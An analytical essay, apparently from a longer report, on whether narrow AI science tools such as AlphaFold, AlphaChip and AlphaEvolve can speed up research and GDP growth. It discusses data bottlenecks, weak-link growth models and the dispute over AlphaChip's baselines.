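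The premise that gains on single tasks raise the pace of whole research processes has less support. The nearest thing to a direct test is Hill and Stein's figure of a 16% to 25% increase in research on newly predicted proteins. If the whole increase were a speed-up, it would match the effect, in Benjamin Jones's model with θ at −1, of a perfect tool for a task that takes 7% to 11% of research spending. The 35% to 40% increase for 2024 would correspond to a task that takes about 15%. These are believable shares for determining protein structures, so the result is roughly what someone who expects strong bottlenecks would have predicted. The true speed-up is probably smaller, since some of the increase must be research that moved from other proteins.

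A gain of this size is still respectable for one tool. It appeared within three years and was still growing when the data ended. In Jones's model, tools for other tasks would each add a further gain, so people who think narrow tools can transform science can fairly say they never expected AlphaFold to transform biology alone.

The case that narrow tools alone can transform the pace of science would be stronger if they had begun to speed up the slower stages of research too. In drug development, that would mean predicting which treatments will fail in patients before anyone runs the trial. Raising the Phase II success rate from 40% to 80% would halve the number of Phase II trials needed for each success, and AI-discovered drugs have so far shown little or no advantage at that stage. Another tool for designing well-tolerated molecules would help much less, because up to 90% of AI-discovered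 drugs already pass Phase I.

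## Why some fields have the data for such tools and others do not

No existing tool predicts which drugs will fail in patients nearly as well as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. The main reason is probably a lack of data. AlphaFold's developers could freely download the results of almost five decades of experiments on protein structures, but nobody has a comparable record of how drugs behave in people.

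### The Protein Data Bank

Those results came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures biologists have worked out by experiment. Before it existed, researchers shared structures by mailing boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* recounts how the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to host an archive after a meeting in 1971. The archive opened that year with seven structures.

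Biologists could at first choose whether to deposit the structures they found in the Protein Data Bank, and the archive grew slowly. It held only 365 structures at the end of 1989, according to *PDB Statistics* from RCSB PDB, the archive's American data centre. That year, after a petition to make deposit a condition of publication, the International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines, and most journals eventually required authors to deposit their structures. The archive held 10,959 by the end of 1999 and 136,161 by the end of 2017. Gene cloning and stronger X-ray sources explain much of this growth, but without the rules laboratories would never have shared many of their structures.

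The archive also needed a common format. Its early files copied the 80-column layout of a punched card, which limited the number of atoms in a file. In the 1990s crystallographers designed a format without that limit, in which every item has a defined meaning. *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* describes how staff also corrected errors in old entries and made the names consistent. Without this work, anyone training a model would have had to work out what each laboratory meant by its labels.

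Accounts differ on how many structures AlphaFold 2 learned from. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), gives about 170,000, roughly the whole archive at the time. But *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system was trained only on structures released by 30 April 2018, when the archive held about 140,000. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024), which describes a rebuilt version of the system trained from scratch, puts the number of unique structures at about 132,000.

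RCSB PDB's *Impact* assumes that reproducing each structure would cost an average of $100,000, or more than $20 billion for the whole archive. At that rate, the 140,000 structures available for training AlphaFold would cost $14 billion. The average is only a round number, but the computation cost far less than the data. Jumper and colleagues trained the model on 128 processor cores in about 11 days, which DeepMind called a relatively modest amount of computation. The archive is also cheap to run. In 2023, the American centre spent about $420 checking and storing each new structure.

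### The prediction contest

Good data would have been less useful without a way to check predictions. In 1994, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published, so no team can have trained its model on the answers. Teams receive the amino-acid sequences and, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, typically have three weeks to return their predictions.

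The main score runs from 0 to 100. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% would score about 84. A score of about 20 is little better than random, and Moult considers 90 roughly competitive with experiment. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest proteins.

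The contest showed developers which methods worked and gave biologists a reason to believe the results. Materials scientists had not agreed on a test of whether a predicted material was new and useful, so they had no equivalent when they argued about GNoME's crystals.

### What a field needs

Protein structure therefore offered many comparable examples, a clear target and a trusted test. The input, a protein's sequence, also largely determines the answer, its shape. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence should, in theory, fully determine the shape. If proteins with the same sequence usually had different shapes, no model could predict shape from sequence alone, however much data it had.

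Some proteins switch between two shapes. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes AlphaFold's successes with these proteins to memorised training structures, which would not help it predict the shapes of a new protein of this kind.

AlphaFold also needs the sequences of related proteins, because the evolutionary differences between them help show which parts of a protein touch. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences. One of their databases contained 2.2 billion sequences, most of them available only because reading genes had become cheap. AlphaFold therefore depended on this very cheap data as well as data that was very expensive per item.

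AlphaFold 2 may not have needed all of the expensive structure data. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained their copy of it on random samples of the structures and scored its predictions from 0 to 1. With 10,000 protein chains it passed 0.81, compared with a peak of 0.83 for the full set. With only 1,000 it reached 0.64, slightly above the median score of the first AlphaFold, which had won the contest in 2018. Variety also mattered, as training on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types gave worse results than training on 5,000 chosen at random.

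The archive passed 10,000 structures in 1999, two decades before AlphaFold 2, which suggests that a lack of structures was not what held the field back for most of that time. But a random sample from 2018 is more varied than the first 10,000 structures biologists deposited, and far fewer related sequences were available in 1999. AlphaFold's designers also had the full archive available when they developed their method. Still, even with enough data, developers may take many more years to find a method that works.

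Weather forecasting meets the same conditions. In 2023, Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of global weather records from the European weather centre. GraphCast beat the centre's leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures tested. The targets are clear quantities such as temperature and wind, and every forecast can be checked within days against weather that was unknown when the forecast was made. The present state of the atmosphere also largely determines what comes next. However, small errors grow until detailed forecasts become useless after about two weeks, so more data would help very little with predicting the weather on a particular day next year.

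Predicting whether a drug will damage people's livers is much harder. DILIrank, a list that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for research, covers 1,036 approved drugs and classes 254 of them as ambiguous. The agency approves only about 50 new drugs a year, so the list can't grow quickly. Drugs that failed in trials would be especially informative, but companies often keep those results private. Liver damage also depends on the dose and on the patient's genes, other medicines and alcohol use, so a drug's chemical structure does not determine whether it will occur. Even data on a million drugs would not solve that problem unless researchers also recorded much more about the patients.

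### Ways to manage without the data

Where scientists know the equations that govern a system, they can calculate examples instead of measuring them. Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, contains more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations on molecules and took about six billion processor-core hours to produce. Each calculation took about 60 core-hours on average, which is far cheaper than most experiments. This approach fails when the equations are too slow to solve or leave out something important. Jumper and colleagues write that physical simulation had proved very difficult even for moderate-sized proteins. A model trained on simulations also learns their errors, so developers still need some measurements to check it.

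A model can also produce some of its own training data. Jumper and colleagues used an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the predictions it rated as reliable. Training the model again on a mixture of these and real structures improved its accuracy considerably. But the early version was already good because it had been trained on the archive. Training on a poor model's predictions would mostly have reproduced that model's mistakes.

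Developers can train a program to play a game without human examples. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing 4.9 million games against itself. This worked because the rules of Go determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won. Biologists have no such rules for a cell, so a program trained on a simulated cell learns only how the simulation behaves.

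In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer without being given examples of good ones, whereas in most experimental science the only real check is another experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by attempting problems and keeping the proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, accepted. It contributed to a silver-medal score on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, and a program can pass every test and still be wrong in cases the tests omit.

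Robot laboratories can make those experiments faster. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, though other chemists disputed whether the materials were new. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 80 years to attempt 100,000 materials. Building more laboratories would shorten this, but robots cannot speed up slow biological processes.

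### Datasets under construction

Some organisations are now building datasets specifically to train AI. In June 2025 the British government announced up to £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium based at the Diamond Light Source, a large X-ray facility near Oxford. The consortium plans to spend five years producing 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached and measuring how strongly they bind. That would average 100,000 a year, more than six times as many as the Protein Data Bank released in 2025.

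The announced funding is only £16 per structure, so it can't be the full cost. The equipment already exists, and once a laboratory can reliably grow crystals of a protein, it can soak a different molecule into each one. This makes the structures much cheaper than the archive's average of $100,000, but less varied. Given what Ahdritz and colleagues found about variety, the number of different proteins may matter more to the resulting tool than the total of 500,000 structures.

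Projects on cells have larger headline numbers. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, began its Billion Cells Project in February 2025. The same month, the company now called Tahoe Therapeutics released Tahoe-100M, which records gene activity in 100 million cancer cells exposed to drugs. But those cells cover only about 60,000 combinations of drug, dose and cell type, with about 1,700 cells each. For a model that has to predict the effect of a new drug, the true number of examples is closer to 60,000 than to 100 million, and may be closer still to the number of different drugs, roughly 1,100.

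The Protein Data Bank is also growing faster than before. RCSB PDB reports a record 20,975 new deposits in 2025, and the total passed 250,000 early in 2026, according to *2026 News* (2026) from wwPDB, the international partnership that runs the archive.

### The earliest date for a tool

If a tool needs data that nobody has collected, its earliest possible date is

start + preparation + (examples needed − examples held) ÷ (examples measured per year) + training and testing

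RNA, the molecule that cells use to carry genetic instructions, folds into shapes as proteins do, but biologists have studied far fewer RNA shapes. The RCSB Protein Data Bank held 1,522 structures containing only RNA at the end of 2020, after a decade in which it added between 55 and 102 a year. If it has since added about 100 a year, the total would now be roughly 2,000.

Suppose an RNA tool as good as AlphaFold would need 10,000 RNA structures, since Ahdritz and colleagues nearly matched their full protein results with that number of protein structures. Laboratories would have to determine another 8,000, which would cost $800 million at $100,000 each. Suppose also that the project starts at the beginning of 2027, that any expansion takes two years of building and hiring before the faster measuring begins, and that developers need a final year to train and test the model.

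| Scenario | Structures per year | Years of measuring | Cost per year | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace, no expansion | 100 | 80 | $10 million | 2108 |
| Tenfold expansion | 1,000 | 8 | $100 million | 2038 |
| Tenfold expansion, training and testing take no time | 1,000 | 8 | $100 million | 2037 |
| Twentyfold expansion | 2,000 | 4 | $200 million | 2034 |
| Tenfold expansion, only 5,000 structures needed | 1,000 | 3 | $100 million | 2033 |

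More computation for training saves at most one year, doubling the number of laboratories saves four, and a method that needs half as many structures saves five. Computation could still matter a lot if it helped developers find such a method or replace some measurements with simulations. The figure of 10,000 structures is a guess. A model already trained on proteins might need fewer RNA structures, or it might need more because RNA is often more flexible.

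New instruments can also speed up measurement. RCSB PDB recorded 412 new structures from electron microscopy in 2016 and 5,793 in 2024, about 14 times as many. But the archive's total yearly releases rose by only 43% over the same period, partly because biologists used the new microscopes for work they would otherwise have done with X-rays. A forecaster should check the total for all methods before assuming that a better instrument will shorten the wait for data.

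Researchers can build many datasets at once. Fifty projects the size of the RNA example would cost $40 billion, but with enough trained people and suitable laboratories, they need not take longer than one. So the delay is less of an obstacle to covering many fields than it first appears, if someone funds the work early. If the projects start one after another, as researchers in each field notice AlphaFold-like successes elsewhere, the last tools could arrive decades after the first.

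If a general AI researcher arrives in 2033, an RNA tool that arrives in 2038 comes too late to speed up the field first. But the general AI researcher would lack the same 8,000 structures. It might design better experiments, learn more from each one, or find a way to do without most of the structures. If it still needed them, it would also have to wait for laboratories to determine them, so a forecast that assumes every science accelerates when general AI arrives would be too early for the fields with the least data.

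## Why gains in a few fields may barely move GDP

Fields with plenty of data will probably get good AI tools long before others. If research in a handful of them speeds up tenfold, the effect on GDP growth depends on how large the industries that use the research are and on what happens to their prices.

### Adding sectors up

An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of output. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year everywhere, until new tools raise the rate to 10% in industries that make up 5% of output. Those industries' contribution to national growth rises from 0.05 percentage points to 0.5, which raises the national rate from 1% to 1.45%. If the tools instead affected industries that make up half of output, productivity in those industries would have to grow by 19% a year for the national rate to reach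 10%.

The 5% share will change, though. When an industry becomes more productive, competition usually lowers its prices. If the price halves and customers buy only slightly more, they spend less on the product, and the industry becomes a smaller part of the economy. Workers and spending move to industries where productivity grows slowly, such as nursing and teaching. Costs in those industries rise because employers have to keep wages in line with the rest of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Industries with slow productivity growth gradually come to dominate the national average.

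The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between the fast industries' products and everything else, which measures how readily customers switch to products that have become cheaper. If the elasticity is 1, the extra purchases exactly offset the lower price and the fast industries' share stays at 5%. The share shrinks if the elasticity is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

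| Elasticity | Share of output after 25 years | Extra national growth at the start | After 25 years | After 50 years | Extra output after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.45 points | 0.15 points | 0.05 points | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 points | 0.45 points | 0.45 points | 25% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 0.45 points | 1.3 points | 3 points | 103% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite productivity in these industries could never raise national output by more than about 11%.

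Computers show which row is more realistic. According to Jones and Tonetti, total factor productivity in the American computer industry grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, while the average for private business since 1950 was 1.2%. The share of business income that goes to computers as capital rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. It fell even though computers are now everywhere, because their price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

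Medicine might be an exception. People in rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on health, and a new treatment often gives them something new to buy. But part of that growth comes from the cost disease, because hospitals need so many staff.

### Weak links across the economy

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which every kind of work is essential and none can easily replace another. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of

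[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP. If σ is ½, the exponent is 1, and infinite software makes the economy about 2% richer. At their preferred σ of 0.3, the gain is less than 1%. Even at ¾ it is only 6%.

They also consider a much larger change, in which AI does half of all labour, roughly the cognitive half, infinitely well. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by about 18%.

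This figure is low partly because it assumes everything else stays the same, which leaves everyone who used to do the cognitive work idle. If those people moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%, without any new machines. For software, moving the freed workers and equipment would raise the gain from 2% to about 4%. The original figures are therefore best read as short-run estimates, though even the longer-run gains are tiny compared with infinite productivity.

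The argument depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, automating the cognitive third of GDP would more than triple output, even if the displaced workers stayed idle. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits because businesses can also respond by automating more tasks, which makes substitution between a fixed set of tasks look easier than it is.

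The model also has a fixed list of tasks, a weakness that matters more for science. Jones and Tonetti treat invention as finding a better way to do something people have always done, as when a tractor replaces an ox. Antibiotics and aeroplanes fit this description awkwardly. Jones and Tonetti say they tried a version with new products but found that it made the model much more complicated while giving many of the same predictions.

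### Simulating the next fifty years

To estimate how much of past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines performed in each decade. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and judge when businesses had automated them, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that the automated share in American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, and that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

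They then calculated that if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them any new tasks, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's history of automation. If ChatGPT had overstated the pace of automation twofold, the lower limit on the machines' yearly advantage would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1. If the conclusion is right, a few tools probably won't transform the economy just by getting better at what they already do.

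The model's projections of the future include research, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, close to the values Bloom and colleagues' data imply. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in production and research, and the extra output funds more research. Population grows by 1% a year. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds, one matching the history of private business and the other the computer industry, where machines' yearly advantage over people was 9.5 points.

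| | Economy follows past private business | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | about 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. In the slower scenario, the results look the same for about 75 years whether that share is zero or 3%. After that, growth explodes if the share is zero, but if it is 3%, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their own tasks.

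The faster scenario passes 20% growth, the tenfold threshold, between 2040 and 2060. It assumes that machines throughout the economy, in care homes and on building sites as well as in laboratories, improve as fast as computers have. It therefore doesn't support the tool-driven route, because narrow tools for scientists would change only part of the research side of the model.

The exact dates are not very reliable. The figures above come from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary. By May, Charles Jones was showing slides with 13% growth in 2040 in the faster scenario, up from 9.6% in the draft. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists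 and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links.

The historical evidence so far supports the economists. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quotes Charles Jones's observation that earlier inventions automating parts of research did not change America's long-run growth rate. Jones suggests in his slides that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may just be the next such invention.

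### The double bottleneck

Weak links limit the gains from scientific tools twice, first among the tasks in a research project and then among the sectors of the economy. Benjamin Jones calls this the "double bottleneck", or "double averaging down".

Suppose tools make scientists infinitely productive at half of their tasks, in fields that serve half of the economy. If no money shifts between tasks, research in those fields goes twice as fast. If productivity was growing by 1% a year everywhere, it now grows by 2% in half of the economy, and the national rate rises to 1.5%. Tools that are infinitely good at a quarter of all research tasks in the economy have therefore raised productivity growth by half. The cost disease then begins to shrink this gain as spending moves towards the slower half of the economy.

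Tenfold growth in the whole economy needs tools that cover most of the work in most fields. If research sped up tenfold in every field, there would be no slow fields to hold back the rest. Whether gains across fields add up therefore depends mainly on how broadly the tools apply, so the fields without data matter more than the fields with the best tools.

### Research or ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that research is the wrong place to look for AI's main economic effect. Their essay, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, came out in a newsletter from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. (The newsletter, Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, publishes its writers' opinions, which the institute does not necessarily share.)

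Erdil and Barnett note that American output per hour of work has risen by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Government statisticians attribute only about 0.2 percentage points of this to research and development by private firms. Adding an outside estimate for public research brings the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so if AI can replace labour, most of the money to be made is in replacing workers outside research.

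They also expect AI to automate much of the general workforce before it fully takes over research, because an AI that could do all of a researcher's tasks could also do most other jobs. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six need abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, using instruments or directing studies.

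The argument about timing is strong against the view that AI will replace scientists first, but it applies much less to narrow tools, because people still handle the samples and instruments. An Effective Altruism Forum comment on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* similarly complains that the essay treats research as either automated or not, and mostly neglects people and AI working together.

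The best objection to the figures is that many of the benefits of research appear in other industries, decades later. Engineers at a telephone company invented the transistor in 1947. By the 1990s, it was raising productivity in shops and banks, where the gains appeared in the statistics as the result of new equipment or better management. Knowledge can't spread until someone discovers it, and firms would soon have little reason to buy more equipment if nobody invented anything better.

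In standard growth theory, when ideas make machines more useful, firms buy more machines until the return falls back to normal. If the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.6, as Erdil and Barnett assume, each point of growth from new ideas eventually becomes about 1.7 points (1 ÷ 0.6) of growth in output per hour. Research's contribution then rises from 0.4 points to 0.67, or from 20% of the total to about 35%. If research ultimately drives all growth in total factor productivity, which was about 0.8% a year, its share rises to 70%.

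Erdil and Barnett anticipate this objection. They find it implausible that research explains most productivity growth, because productivity differs so much between places and periods for other reasons. Even if Bloom and colleagues are right to credit research with all of it, they say, 1% more research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. But American firms and universities spend far less on researchers' wages than the economy spends on wages overall. On these numbers, automating a given amount of research work would eventually raise output several times as much as automating the same amount of other work.

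Both sides can therefore be partly right. Most of AI's total value could come from ordinary work because there is so much more of it, while a small number of AI tools would still do the most good in laboratories. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that fully automated R&D and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. That would be remarkable, but a rise from 2% to 5% is well short of tenfold, and even that rise requires complete automation of R&D.

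The long delay in the transistor example is a problem for the tool-driven route, which has to transform the economy before a general AI researcher arrives. Charles Jones notes that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race showed they could work.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up what people pay for goods and services, so it counts a medicine at its price, however many lives the medicine saves. If a cheap pill replaces years of expensive treatment, GDP may not fall, because patients spend the savings on other things. But their recovery adds to GDP only if they work more. AlphaFold's database is free, so biologists' use of it adds nothing to GDP until it leads to something that someone sells.

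Longer lives can even lower GDP per person. If everyone works for 40 years and lives to 80, half the population is working at any time. If they live to 90 and retire at the same age, the working share drops to 44% and output per person falls by 11%, although nearly everyone would prefer the longer life.

Economists can roughly estimate the value that GDP leaves out. In his slides, Charles Jones uses a standard figure of $10 million for the value of a statistical life, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He applies this to the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the same arithmetic works for medicine. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. A drug that prevented a ninth of those deaths would reduce the average person's yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 a year, or more than a tenth of GDP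 per head. If the drug cost $100 a year, it would appear in GDP as about $100. The true value would be lower than $10,000, since many of the people saved would be very old, but still far more than the price.

Narrow tools could therefore transform medicine while barely changing GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health or clean energy might matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. Forecasters who define transformative AI by economic growth would miss such a change, or date it much too late.

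Health has a double bottleneck too, as Benjamin Jones points out in a footnote. People depend on many organs, and the failure of any one can kill them. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so a cure for one disease that prevented a fifth of deaths at every age would give each adult the risk of someone about two and a half years younger. Most people saved by a cure for cancer would later die of something else. Adding decades to life expectancy requires progress against heart disease, dementia, stroke and many other conditions at once, and so requires tools for many fields.

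Claims of a transformation still need evidence, even though GDP is a weak measure of it. Most rich countries have data on death rates from particular diseases and years of healthy life, and a tenfold acceleration in medicine would show up there. But that acceleration would do little to start the feedback loop behind explosive growth, which needs extra output that people can invest in more machines.

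### Productivity in 2026

American productivity has been growing faster. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the data for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026 and found that output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and had grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the extra 0.7 points lasted for ten years, GDP per person would be 7% higher than it would have been otherwise. Productivity grew even faster between 1995 and 2004, at nearly 3% a year.

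Syverson thinks AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration on its own, since it began when spending on AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and founding companies at unusually high rates as the pandemic ended. AI may be contributing by now. Industries that had adopted more AI by 2025 tended to improve their contribution to productivity growth more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be chance. It becomes more than twice as strong if retail, which improved a lot with little AI, is left out, but Syverson admits there is no good statistical reason to do that.

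The figures may also understate AI's effect. Firms that adopt a new technology spend years retraining staff and reorganising, and national accounts record the cost of this work without counting the result as an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Syverson and his colleagues found that the period of understatement could last well over a decade for earlier technologies.

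Forecasts for the next ten years also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the gain at 0.7 points.

None of these figures isolates the effect of scientific tools. Syverson's data cover businesses using AI of any kind, and adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services. If narrow tools had already caused a tenfold acceleration in industries making up 5% of output, they would have added 0.45 points, nearly two thirds of the recent increase. Economists could not distinguish that contribution from the effect of a busy labour market by looking at the national total alone, so they would have to examine productivity and prices in the industries that use the research.

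## Tools that design chips and discover algorithms

Chips and software make up only a few per cent of the American economy, so better ways of designing them would add little to GDP directly. They matter more because AI developers build with them. A better chip or training algorithm makes every later AI system cheaper to train or run, including the tools that chemists and biologists use, whereas a newly predicted protein structure does little to help anyone build the next system. If narrow tools can start a self-sustaining acceleration in any field, it will probably be in chip and algorithm design.

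These fields also lack two obstacles found in other sciences. A computer can score a chip layout or an algorithm, so nobody has to spend decades collecting examples first. And if φ is about 0.8, as for Moore's law, the extra growth from a good tool would fade far more slowly than in the economy as a whole.

### AlphaChip and its baselines

A chip contains many small standard parts and some large blocks, called macros, such as memory arrays and processor cores. The positions of the macros affect the chip's wire length, power use and speed. There are far too many possible layouts to try them all. Google's AlphaChip treats layout as a game in which each move places one macro.

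The board is a grid laid over the chip. A neural network places the macros on it one at a time, and a conventional program then arranges clusters of the small parts around them. The network receives a score only after all of these are placed, based on wire length, density and congestion. Over many games, it learns which early moves lead to good scores. The score is a proxy, because engineers can't measure a layout's real power use and timing until slower software has finished the wiring. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the network practises on blocks from earlier generations of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), before it works on current ones.

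AlphaChip, which designs chip layouts, is a narrow tool by every test. Its developers, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021) that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat human ones on power, performance and area. The human layouts in an earlier preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), had taken a professional team several weeks. Google DeepMind says that every TPU generation since 2020 contains AlphaChip layouts, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

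Critics doubt that AlphaChip is better than older software. The main alternative is simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that starts with any layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that improve the score and, early on, some that make it worse, which helps it escape mediocre layouts. A 2022 study inside Google claimed that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from independent tests.

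Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the method as the *Nature* paper describes it. They said the tests left out the practice stage, used too little computing power, might have stopped training too early and relied on outdated manufacturing technologies.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with these objections in mind. They started from the trained network that Google released in August 2024 and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. They also collected training data with about ten times as many parallel jobs as before and trained for twice as long as suggested. Across nine test cases, annealing got the best proxy score in six. It produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven, though AlphaChip had better timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six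 cases.

The results for one of those larger designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, show how much the choice of baseline matters:

| Method | Proxy score (lower is better) | Final wire length compared with AlphaChip | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 0.97 | – | 21,507 processor-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 13% shorter | 896 processor-hours |
| Commercial placement software | 1.02 | 30% shorter | 2.6 processor-hours |
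| Human experts | 1.26 | 22% shorter | under 12 hours of work |

The human layout had the worst proxy score, but its wires were much shorter than AlphaChip's and its timing was better. At least on this design, the proxy score that AlphaChip optimized was a poor measure of layout quality. AlphaChip also used about 8,000 times as much computing as the commercial software.

The dispute isn't settled. According to Cheng and colleagues, Google still had not released all of the data and code behind the *Nature* paper as of November 2025. Google's engineers can train AlphaChip on private TPU designs, and that version may well be better than the public one. Google's willingness to manufacture chips with AlphaChip's layouts suggests that the layouts are good, but not that they are better than what the best commercial software would have produced. The critics have the stronger case on designs that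 outsiders can check.

Even a clear win would not bring new chips much sooner. If a chip takes two years to design and manufacture, and placing the macros takes six weeks, doing that step instantly would cut the total time by about 6%. The larger benefit would come from shorter wires, which could make every copy of the chip faster or more efficient.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms

AlphaChip only places macros, whereas Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can work on almost any program whose results a computer can score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that the user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a first program, typically a naive one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) adds that the user normally also provides the evaluator, which scores each attempt. For example, a user who wants to improve how a data centre assigns jobs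 to machines might supply a first program that picks the emptiest machine and an evaluator that measures wasted capacity.

AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs it has so far, uses a language model to change them, and then runs and scores the new versions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranking programs that give correct results go back into the collection for the next round. The system also keeps a variety of programs, for example by evolving several populations separately, because a program that scores slightly lower now may lead to a better one later.

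The automatic test makes the method reliable but limits where it can be used. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends AlphaEvolve for fields where people can measure progress clearly and systematically, such as mathematics and computer science. Even there, writing a good test can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts put in significant effort over many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system towards valid solutions, so a two-day search can depend on much longer human work.

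AlphaEvolve can count as a narrow tool, but it relies on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, so its success is weak evidence that narrow tools can get far ahead of general AI. A Gemini good enough to make AlphaEvolve extraordinary might also be close to doing the rest of a researcher's job.

### What AlphaEvolve has saved

Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve discovered a scheduling method that continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that performs a heavily used calculation, by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

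The last two figures show how quickly a bottleneck appears. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

Savings of 1% are worth a lot of money to a company with Google's computing bills, but they are small compared with the growth in computing capacity. The total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has been doubling every ten months, which means it grows by 1.7% in about a week. To matter for timelines, AlphaEvolve would have to find savings of this size continually, or much bigger ones.

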